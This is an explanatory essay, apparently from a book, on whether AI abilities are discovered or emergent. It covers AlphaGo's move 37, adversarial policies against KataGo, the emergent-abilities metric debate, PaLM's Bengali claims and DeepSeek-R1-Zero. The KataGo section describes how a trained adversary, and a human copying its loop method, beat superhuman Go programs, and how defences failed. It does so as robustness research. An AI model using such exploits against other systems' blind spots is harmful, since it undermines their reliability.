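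Later that year, Fan Hui and two leading Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, wrote commentaries on all five games. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, quotes Fan Hui's praise for "creative new strategies" from a program "unconstrained by human biases". DeepMind published the commentaries, and Fan Hui had been advising the AlphaGo team, so he was not a neutral judge. AlphaGo was also only partly "unconstrained by human biases", because its first suggestions came from human games.

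### Whether it was good, and whether it won the game

Later programs confirm that the move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo. KataGo would have first exchanged a move and a reply elsewhere on the board, then played the same move. KataGo and AlphaGo use similar methods and might share some mistakes, but KataGo's evaluation did not come from AlphaGo or from the commentators who came to admire the move.

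The claim that move 37 won the game is much harder to defend. Hassabis calls the move "decisive" and writes that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position. The British Go Association's match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, describes the move as apparently the turning point.

A perfect evaluation of a position already takes the player's best move into account, so playing that move can't improve the player's prospects. They improve only when the opponent makes a mistake. A move can still be decisive if every alternative is much worse, but AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good as move 37. Lee's reply was fine, and by Wu's account, modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves.

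The reports from the day fit this account better than a sudden turning point. The American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo was confident of winning from about halfway through, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Halfway through the 211-move game was nearly seventy moves after move 37. Lee said he had never felt he was leading. Another professional, commentating at around move 150, still couldn't point to a clear mistake by Lee.

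In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that people who lose to today's programs seldom make one big error. They usually make a long series of choices that each give up a fraction of a point, too little for anyone to notice at the time. Lee may have lost the second game, best remembered for move 37, in much the same way.

AlphaGo could have chosen move 37 without foreseeing how the stone would prove useful a hundred moves later. Its value network had learned which kinds of position tend to lead to a win, and a stone that helps several groups at once is likely to be useful in many different continuations.

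### Two surprising moves that were not sound

Three days after move 37, in the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which became almost as famous. AlphaGo was about ten points ahead at the time and had built a large area at the top of the board. Lee wedged a white stone between black ones, which turned the game in his favor, and he went on to win. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

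Go Magic reports that Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 should not have worked by the standards of today's programs, because Black was still comfortably ahead after it. Players suspected this within hours. In the forum post *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked whether White had anything better than a doubtful fight for survival if Black answered one point away from where AlphaGo did. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, said in June 2016 that they had fixed the weakness and that the program would now answer correctly and keep its lead.

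WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reported a tweet from Hassabis saying that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but thought it was doing well until move 87. He then explained that by "thought" he only meant the output of the value network, which had been around 70 per cent at move 79 and then fell sharply.

The search rule may explain why AlphaGo was unprepared. It also applies to the opponent's moves, so a white reply with a prior of 0.0001 gets very few simulations. AlphaGo could have played towards this position for several moves while barely searching the wedge at move 78, which had the same low prior that made move 37 hard to find.

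The third example comes from chess. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing to Kasparov when it made a rook move on its 44th turn that looked pointless, and it resigned soon afterwards. Kasparov and his team looked for a reason for the move and concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated frighteningly far ahead and found that the natural alternative would also lose, some twenty moves later.

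Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, gave a different explanation to the writer Nate Silver, who published it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He said a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random. The bug is the better supported explanation, because Campbell had worked on the program, while Kasparov's team could only infer from the board why it made the move. Kasparov lost the second game. Silver suggests that the rook move had unsettled him, but Kasparov denies this.

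Experts looked for deep reasons behind all three moves. Modern programs would play the first and can refute the second. If Campbell is right, there was no deep reason for the third.

### Beating KataGo with bad moves

A program that chooses a good move may not understand why the move is good. Nobody outside DeepMind could test AlphaGo for this, but researchers have tested KataGo, which plays much better.

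Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial policies in Go*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, reviewed a typical game and found the program's moves poor from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was over 90 per cent, and Pelrine thought a good human player would have been just as far ahead.

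To set the trap, the adversary first built a small group that any normal player would consider dead. From move 74, it used those stones to begin surrounding one of KataGo's groups, which it led KataGo to extend into a closed loop. More than a hundred moves later, the group was in danger of capture. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it and won by a huge margin with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the group.

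Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge whether groups in a loop are safe, and such groups hardly ever arise in normal play. In another game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250 and above 99 per cent at move 254. It lost the group at move 273.

More search does not reliably help. In positions from five games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move, it still failed to find the right move with a billion. The search averages the network's evaluations, so if the network misjudges the loop in nearly every continuation, searching more continuations will not correct the average.

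The adversary's moves in these games were strange from the start, but KataGo still built a winning position easily, so unfamiliar play alone was not enough to make it collapse. The failure depended on the loop, even though a loop is captured under the same rules as any other group. A beginner who knows those rules can apply them to a group of any shape, but KataGo could judge whether a group was alive only if its shape was like those it had seen before.

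Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program playing online. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs that the adversary had never trained against. Programs trained in similar ways therefore share mistakes, so KataGo's favourable evaluation of move 37 calls for some caution. But the move 37 position had no loops, and strong human players also came to approve of the move.

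### Attempts at a defence

Morse told Lantz that KataGo's developers had trained it on the positions it got wrong, and that the well-known attack no longer works. He is sure that KataGo has other weaknesses but finds them "kind of boring", because further training can remove each one, and because people who looked for a human champion's mistakes would find some too.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences: KataGo's own extra training on loop positions, alternating between training new attackers and training the program against them, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs could resist the old attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, in 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the loop.

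This last result counts against Morse's comparison with human mistakes. A person who has lost a looped group and understood why does not later fall for a slightly different loop. The defended programs seem to have learned particular loops rather than the general principle that a group of any shape can run out of room.

### Shin Jinseo's match with a handicap

In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo for a car and a large cash prize. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

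Because of the handicap, the match measures KataGo's lead over people and does not show that they have caught up. Professionals had played many casual games at the same handicap against FineArt, another strong program, and lost about 90 per cent of them. The organisers also turned off KataGo's special mode for handicap games and did not let it calculate during Shin's turns. These restrictions may be lifted for next year's match.

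Shin did not use the loop attack. He won partly because he knew what he was playing against. In the second game he chose a long and very complicated corner sequence that uses up a lot of the board, which suits a player who starts ahead. He had memorised the right answers with KataGo's help. KataGo played the sequence out, and according to Morse, it could not allow for the possibility that its opponent might have memorised them. In the third game Shin gave up small amounts of his lead to make the position simpler.

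Morse also thinks that Shin was the better calculator in this match and that KataGo was far better at judging which of two quiet positions is preferable, contrary to a common assumption about how human and AI players differ. Move 37 required the second skill, because it involved no sharp tactics and its value lay in how the stone would affect the whole board much later.

In the match, the best human player needed two extra stones to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, but an amateur using the attack beat it without any. The match result therefore doesn't measure how well KataGo resists such attacks. Morse believes that KataGo is within about one stone of perfect play, which may well be true when its opponent is trying to play good Go.

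### What people have learned from the programs

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere looked for teachable ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also taught itself chess. Finding such ideas would suggest that the network had learned more than reactions to familiar positions. The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the numbers inside the network that separates positions where an idea applies from those where it does not. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it was unlike what they found in human games.

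They then tried to teach the concepts to four leading chess grandmasters. Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set. But the study was small and compared each grandmaster only with their own earlier score, so part of the gain could have come from practice with the format or from easier puzzles.

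Still, this is some of the best evidence for the discovery reading. The grandmasters applied what they learned from one set of positions to others, so the network's preferences followed some regularity that a person could learn and reuse, rather than being a separate reaction to each position. The result does not show that AlphaZero could detect where its concepts stop working, which is the test that KataGo failed.

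Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered other human ideas besides the joseki, including endgames and the life and death of groups. It mastered ladders only much later, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. A person can follow a ladder by reading out one forced move after another across the board. A network that learns mostly from overall patterns may find this harder than a subtle question of influence.

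In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chances of winning compared with the program's own choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and those new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

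The study used KataGo to evaluate play, and many of these players had also learned from it. Anyone who copied its openings would have scored better whether or not they understood them. The study also can't isolate the influence of move 37, because professionals soon had strong programs of their own to practise with, which probably mattered far more than one game.

Morse says he uses KataGo to test his theories when he studies. He might think, for example, that changing the order of two moves will gain him half a point, so he enters the moves to check. Sometimes the program's estimate drops by three points instead. The estimate comes without an explanation, so he has to work out the reason himself and try again.

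## Whether language models' abilities appear suddenly

The story about language models rests on a comparison between models of different sizes, while the stories about Breakout, hide-and-seek and Go each concern something one system did. Small models fail a test and a larger model of the same design passes it, seemingly with no gradual improvement in between. How sudden the improvement looks depends partly on how many sizes the researchers compared and how they scored the answers.

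### The abilities on the list

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent only if scores, plotted against model size, stayed near the level of random guessing up to some critical size and then rose well above it. They likened this to a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to ice.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists tasks that a model attempts after seeing a few solved examples, such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, or taking MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to mathematics. It also lists techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved that of models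 with about 100 billion.

The model size at which an ability appears varies widely. Writing out the intermediate steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters do eight-digit addition. Success on the Word in Context test, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required the largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

Wei's team also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They classed only 67, about a third, as emergent, meaning that performance improved suddenly, and 58 as improving smoothly. No model beat guessing on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these categories. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic, the standard example, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, and performance on five versions of a simple arithmetic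 test improved smoothly.

### The arithmetic curve

GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested its arithmetic with questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" The jump that Wei and colleagues reported at 13 billion parameters, the next size up from 6.7 billion, was on a test combining three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Adding four- or five-digit numbers needed the 175-billion model. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), that model got 100 per cent of two-digit additions right, 80.4 per cent of three-digit, 25.5 per cent of four-digit and 9.3 per cent of five-digit.

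The graphs have few points in the range where scores seem to jump. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher has no MMLU results between 7 and 280 billion. A steady rise across such a gap would look the same on the graph as a sudden jump in the middle of it.

People often confuse the claim that these curves change sharply with the claim that nobody could have predicted the change. Water boils suddenly but at a known temperature, while an exchange rate can drift slowly all year and still surprise every forecaster. Wei and colleagues' definition combines the two claims, because they infer that an ability was unpredictable from its absence in smaller models.

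### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a researcher can create both the sharpness and the apparent unpredictability by choosing a particular metric. They started from the well-established finding that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they let the loss on each token be

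loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the chance of getting one token right is

p = e^(−loss)

This also rises smoothly with size. Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and that the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is about p × p × … × p, or p^L. A metric that counts wrong tokens gives about L × (1 − p) instead. For an answer of five tokens:

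| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so a model that gets half its tokens right can score close to zero even though it has partly learned the task. The effect is stronger for longer answers. On 20-token answers, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time scores about 1 per cent, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time scores 36 per cent.

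Small tests make abilities seem to appear even more suddenly. If a model has a 0.3 probability of getting each token right, it would get a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero, and the researchers would record the ability as absent.

Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different argument, since the model only has to pick one option. It scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A model's probability for the correct option could rise from 0.20 to 0.45 and its score would still be 0 if it gave a wrong option 0.50. A little more improvement would then raise the score to 1.

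Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, and GPT-3's scores show how rough the approximation is. The largest model scored 80.4 per cent on three-digit addition. If it had the same chance of getting each digit right in every sum, that chance would be about 0.93, and it should have scored about 75 per cent on four-digit addition, but it scored 25.5 per cent. Longer sums require more carrying, and GPT-3 also splits numbers into chunks that don't always match their digits, so each part of the answer probably becomes harder to get right. However, the argument depends only on accuracy per token rising smoothly, not on this exact formula.

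### Changing the metric and keeping the answers

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Performance on the longer answers jumped with model size under exact match, but improved steadily under token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. When they tested the models on more questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. The smaller models therefore had some ability, but succeeded too rarely for a small test to detect it.

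This is good evidence against a jump from nothing, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steep rise somewhere between the last two, which differ in size by a factor of 26, would not have shown up.

The researchers could not query most of the other models on Wei's list, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. Of the 39 metrics that the benchmark's contributors preferred, at most five showed possible emergent abilities. In Wei's hand-labelled data, more than 92 per cent of the emergent cases came from two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those metrics. If most tasks did, most emergent cases would come from those two metrics whatever the cause.

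Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test using the public outputs of Google's LaMDA. The model had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared when the researchers rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. In other experiments, they trained networks to recognise handwritten characters or digits and gave credit only when a network got several in a row right. This score jumped, although accuracy on single images had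 improved steadily.

This is a controlled test because only the metric changed, not the networks. It proves that a metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, but it does not show that this happened in any particular language model. The GPT-3 and LaMDA results address that question for only some tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some of the published jumps were due to chance, since people had looked for them across about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models. Their paper gives the number of combinations as about a million, but these figures multiply to only 88,000, which is still enough for a few jumps to appear by chance.

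In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more narrowly that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that nothing in it rules out emergent abilities in large language models.

### Whether the metric explains everything

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation a year earlier and judged it incomplete. On three BIG-Bench tasks where the model writes out an answer, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues reply convincingly that, in their simulations, BLEU and one version of ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate changes slightly. BLEU, as usually calculated, gives zero to an answer that shares no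 run of four words with the reference, so a metric that gives partial credit can still hide gradual progress.

Wei also objected that many emergent tasks are multiple choice, so there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer's reply to this is less complete. All-or-nothing grading explains why the score on a single question jumps, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If models start getting different questions right at different sizes, the average should rise gradually. For it to stay flat and then climb, models must start to succeed on many questions at around the same size, and the grading rule does not explain why they would.

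There is also the practical objection that people who use a model often care only about whether the whole answer is right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For these users, the jump from 3 to 59 per cent in the table is real and may decide whether the model is worth using. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric may depend on human preferences. But this objection shows only that a model's usefulness can rise suddenly. The model itself may have been improving steadily, and someone who had measured its accuracy per token could have seen that it was getting close to being useful.

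### When a smooth score conceals a flat ability

A continuous metric can mislead in the opposite direction, by showing steady progress when the model is getting no better at the task. For example, a small model might answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, but always give its guess a probability of 99 per cent. Its loss would be 0.01 when it was right and 4.61 when it was wrong, for an average of 2.31 if it was right half the time. A larger model that gave 50 per cent to each option would always have a loss of 0.69. The loss would have fallen by more than two thirds, although neither model could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

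Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, where LaMDA's loss on the correct answers fell with size even while its scores stayed at zero or at the level of guessing. This gives the mirage argument some support. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the *wrong* answers fell as well, because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain size, which was also where accuracy rose.

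The problem affects the Brier score too. In the yes-or-no example, the squared error on the correct answer falls from about 0.49 to 0.25 without any gain in knowledge. So LaMDA's smooth Brier curves alone do not prove that the model was gradually learning those tasks.

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. The smallest models gave almost no probability to the correct name. Larger ones had learned that the question called for a president, but put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions. Only even larger models got both right. The smooth improvement in loss therefore reflected progress on two different abilities, recognising that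 the answer is a president and telling the second president from the first.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) dealt with several of these problems at once. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, varying only the size of the model and the amount of text. The main experiment used models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, so their curves have many more points than Wei's.

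Plotted against pretraining loss instead of size, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a large model that reached it sooner.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 roughly means that the model typically gives the correct next token an 11 per cent probability. The four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

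The metric alone is unlikely to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Du and colleagues used accuracy to score models on both MMLU and RACE, a reading test. The two tests use multiple-choice questions and solved examples in similar ways, but scores improved smoothly only on RACE. They suspect this is because MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies an article containing the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many fields.

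For MMLU and C-Eval, they also tried continuous metrics. The probability given to the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but the researchers worked out what it would be for a model that knew nothing and gave each of the four options a probability of 25 per cent:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than this. The early improvement was the false kind in the yes-or-no example.

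The result supports a sudden start, but after the threshold, performance climbed gradually as the loss fell. The team did not apply continuous metrics to the word problems, where a model must get a whole number right to score at all, so the mirage argument could still explain part of the flat stretch there. The figure of 2.2 holds only for their text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

A loss threshold would help explain why critical sizes differ so much between model families. Wei and colleagues noticed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggested that PaLM had better training data. If abilities depend on how well a model predicts text, better data could give a smaller model abilities that a larger one lacks.

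### Training runs that split into two groups

All these studies compare models that developers usually trained only once at each size. Training involves chance, because a random seed sets the network's starting values and may also set the order of its data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that some discontinuities remain after a change of metric. In these cases, the results of training runs split into two groups depending on the seed.

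Both sides can be right if training runs split this way. Suppose that each run either learns a task and scores 90 or fails to learn it and scores 10, and that the share of runs that learn it is one in ten at a small model size, five in ten at a medium size and nine in ten at a large one. The average score rises gradually, from 18 to 50 to 82, but no model scores 50. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump, and the size at which it appears will depend on luck. Extending the curve from smaller models would then show only how likely the next model is to have the ability.

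Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, which *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes in its review of earlier work. Small networks learning arithmetic on a limited set of numbers first memorised their training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. This may not carry over to large language models, because the small networks saw the same few examples repeatedly, unlike a large language model in pretraining.

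Hong and Hong's own experiment used a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. They found a transition in statistics such as word length and the number of correctly spelled words, at a point where the loss did nothing unusual. The loss averages over every character, so a change in one aspect of the text could easily have little effect on it. But a word is correct only if all its letters are, so the count of correct words, like exact match, can make gradual improvement look sudden. One small model is also weak evidence for their suggestion that such transitions are a general feature of training.

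### Whether a curve can settle the matter

In a 2025 paper that Berti and colleagues summarise, the complexity scientist David Krakauer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argue that a jump in a benchmark score is the wrong kind of evidence for emergence, however one measures it. In physics, the pressure of a gas is emergent because people can use it to predict what the gas will do without following each molecule. How sharply anything changes has little to do with it. By analogy, an ability would be emergent in a language model if the network had organised itself so that a few internal quantities could explain and predict the behaviour without reference to billions of separate parameters.

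For example, to test whether a model has learned a procedure for adding, researchers might look inside the network for a quantity that represents the carried digit, change it from 0 to 1, and see whether the answer changes as it should. If it does, that would be evidence of such a procedure, even if the model's scores had improved smoothly. If they found only memorised sums, a sudden rise in the score would not make the ability emergent.

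Krakauer and his colleagues set a higher standard for language models than for a gas. The molecules in a gas are simple and identical, and they produce pressure by following simple rules. A language model has absorbed a great deal of structure from human writing, so an impressive answer may reflect that structure rather than any reorganisation inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and conclude that most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have not been tested against it.

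The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the abilities of deep neural networks are emergent in general because they arise from the interaction of many simple units and nobody can work them out from the units alone. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it applies as much to abilities that improved smoothly as to those that appeared suddenly, so it doesn't help predict whether the next model will do something its predecessors could not.

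Krakauer's test could show what kind of ability a model has, a question closer to whether AlphaGo understood move 37. The practical worry about sudden abilities, however, is whether anyone will predict them, and the curves still matter for that.

### Predicting a jump

Forecasts based on scores alone have a bad record. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test at every size, Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its design, which lets it read text only from left to right. They proposed building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later passed the test with the same general design because it was larger.

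If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a better method is to measure accuracy per token in small models, extend that smooth curve, and calculate the exact-match score from it. This should work fairly well for short answers. For long ones, a small error in the per-token forecast becomes a large error in the score. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 on a 20-token answer and the true figure is 0.90, the score will be 12 per cent instead of 36. Schaeffer and colleagues also explained jumps that people already knew about, which is easier than predicting one.

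Pretraining loss can also help predict when an ability will appear, because researchers can predict the loss itself well. Wei and colleagues note that it declines smoothly over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. Once researchers know that MMLU scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2, they can estimate when another model trained on the same text will reach that loss. But Du and colleagues could identify this threshold only because some of their models had crossed it. Before that, scores were flat, so researchers couldn't tell from them where the threshold was or whether there was one.

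Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether someone who has only models that score at chance on a task can predict if the next generation will do better. Their method uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning moves the jump in performance to less capable models, so a fine-tuned model may start to succeed at a size where the ordinary version still fails. The more examples the model gets, the earlier the jump comes. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results, which let them estimate where the jump would occur without fine-tuning.

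The researchers tested this method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger models had already shown a jump. In some cases they could accurately predict, from small models alone, whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is a real advance on extrapolating from small models' flat scores, but the range is short. The largest version of GPT-3 took nearly 14 times as much compute as the next largest, and the largest PaLM took almost 9 times as much, so both steps would have been too large for the method to predict.

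Berti and colleagues list several other approaches, such as using easier tasks as a guide to harder ones. One approach, called PassUntil, has a model attempt each problem until it succeeds. This makes very low success rates measurable. Small tests couldn't detect them, which made GPT-3's smaller versions look incapable.

### Which claim holds for which tasks

The evidence differs so much between tasks that a general verdict on "emergent abilities" would be misleading.

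| Task | Whether the change is sharp | Whether it was predictable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's arithmetic | Mostly an effect of exact match; smaller models sometimes succeed | Roughly, from accuracy per token |
| RACE and seven other benchmarks in Du's study | No | Yes, from pretraining loss |
| MMLU and C-Eval | Improvement starts at a threshold, even under continuous metrics, and is then gradual | Yes once the threshold is known; for MMLU, sometimes a little earlier by fine-tuning |
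| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | There is a threshold, but exact match may account for part of it | Sometimes, over a short range, by fine-tuning |
| LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench | Unclear, because the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge | Not from the loss, according to Wei and colleagues |

These studies give little support to the popular idea that models leap from no ability to high ability. A weaker version of the idea holds for broad exams such as MMLU, on which models make no measurable progress for a long time and then begin to improve.

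The claim that abilities are unpredictable has held up better than the claim that they appear suddenly. Even the most successful forecasts required someone to first choose a task, write a test for it and, in Snell's method, collect examples to train on. Developers can't use these methods to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

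## Whether the ability was new or already in the training data

An ability that appears suddenly in a language model may still have come from its training text. Some famous stories include the stronger claim that a model taught itself something nobody had shown it. To test that claim, researchers have to search the training text or examine an earlier version of the model.

### The Google model and Bengali

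On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report about AI at Google. As an example of a machine teaching itself an unexpected skill, the report described a Google program that adapted after somebody prompted it in Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". The transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, attributes this line to the narrator. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with very little prompting the program could "translate all of Bengali". Quartz repeated the claim, and The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* attributed the narrator's line to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

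The program was PaLM, and its training data did include Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed this out within days, according to BuzzFeed News. Google's paper on PaLM gave Bengali's share of the data as 0.026 per cent. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share comes to about 200 million tokens, or 2,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said the model had been trained to complete sentences in Bengali and in English, and had learned to translate between them without being trained to. This is a more reasonable claim, but Pichai had gone further in 2022, when he told a conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

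PaLM's training data included thousands of Bengali sentences with English translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched that data for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. They used a neural network to give sentences with similar meanings similar numerical codes, then paired the sentences whose codes were closest. They found 43,046 Bengali-English pairs, and more than 30 million pairs across all the languages. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, and their paper came out the month after the broadcast.

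To test whether models need these pairs to translate, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up only 0.5 per cent of the training examples. They measured translation into English with BLEU, the word-overlap metric. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing the passages cut the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1, but that of a model with 8 billion only from 24.0 to 22.2. The effect may have been smaller still in PaLM, which had 540 billion. For the group of less common languages that includes Bengali, both small models translated so badly with or without the passages that the comparison is of little use. Google's spokesperson may therefore have been partly right that the model could learn to translate from separate texts in each language, but nobody has shown this for Bengali.

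The same paper helps explain what Manyika saw. When the researchers asked the full PaLM to translate English into Bengali and labelled the space for the answer with the English word "Bengali", it answered in Bengali only two thirds of the time. When they used the Bengali name for the language instead, it did so 99.5 per cent of the time, and its translation score rose from 27.8 to 43.5 out of 100. Changing one word in a prompt cannot teach a model a language, so the new prompt brought out an ability that PaLM already had.

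### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had made by training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model received a reward for a correct final answer in the required format, and nobody showed it worked solutions at this stage. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

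Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Around this time it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The January version of the paper, as quoted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), called this an aha moment for the researchers as well as the model. Many readers concluded that a machine had learned to check its own work from reward alone.

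The training method, GRPO, gives a reason to doubt this, because it can only reinforce something the model already does at least occasionally. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens in answers with a positive result more probable and those in answers with a negative result less probable. Suppose two answers out of eight are right and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

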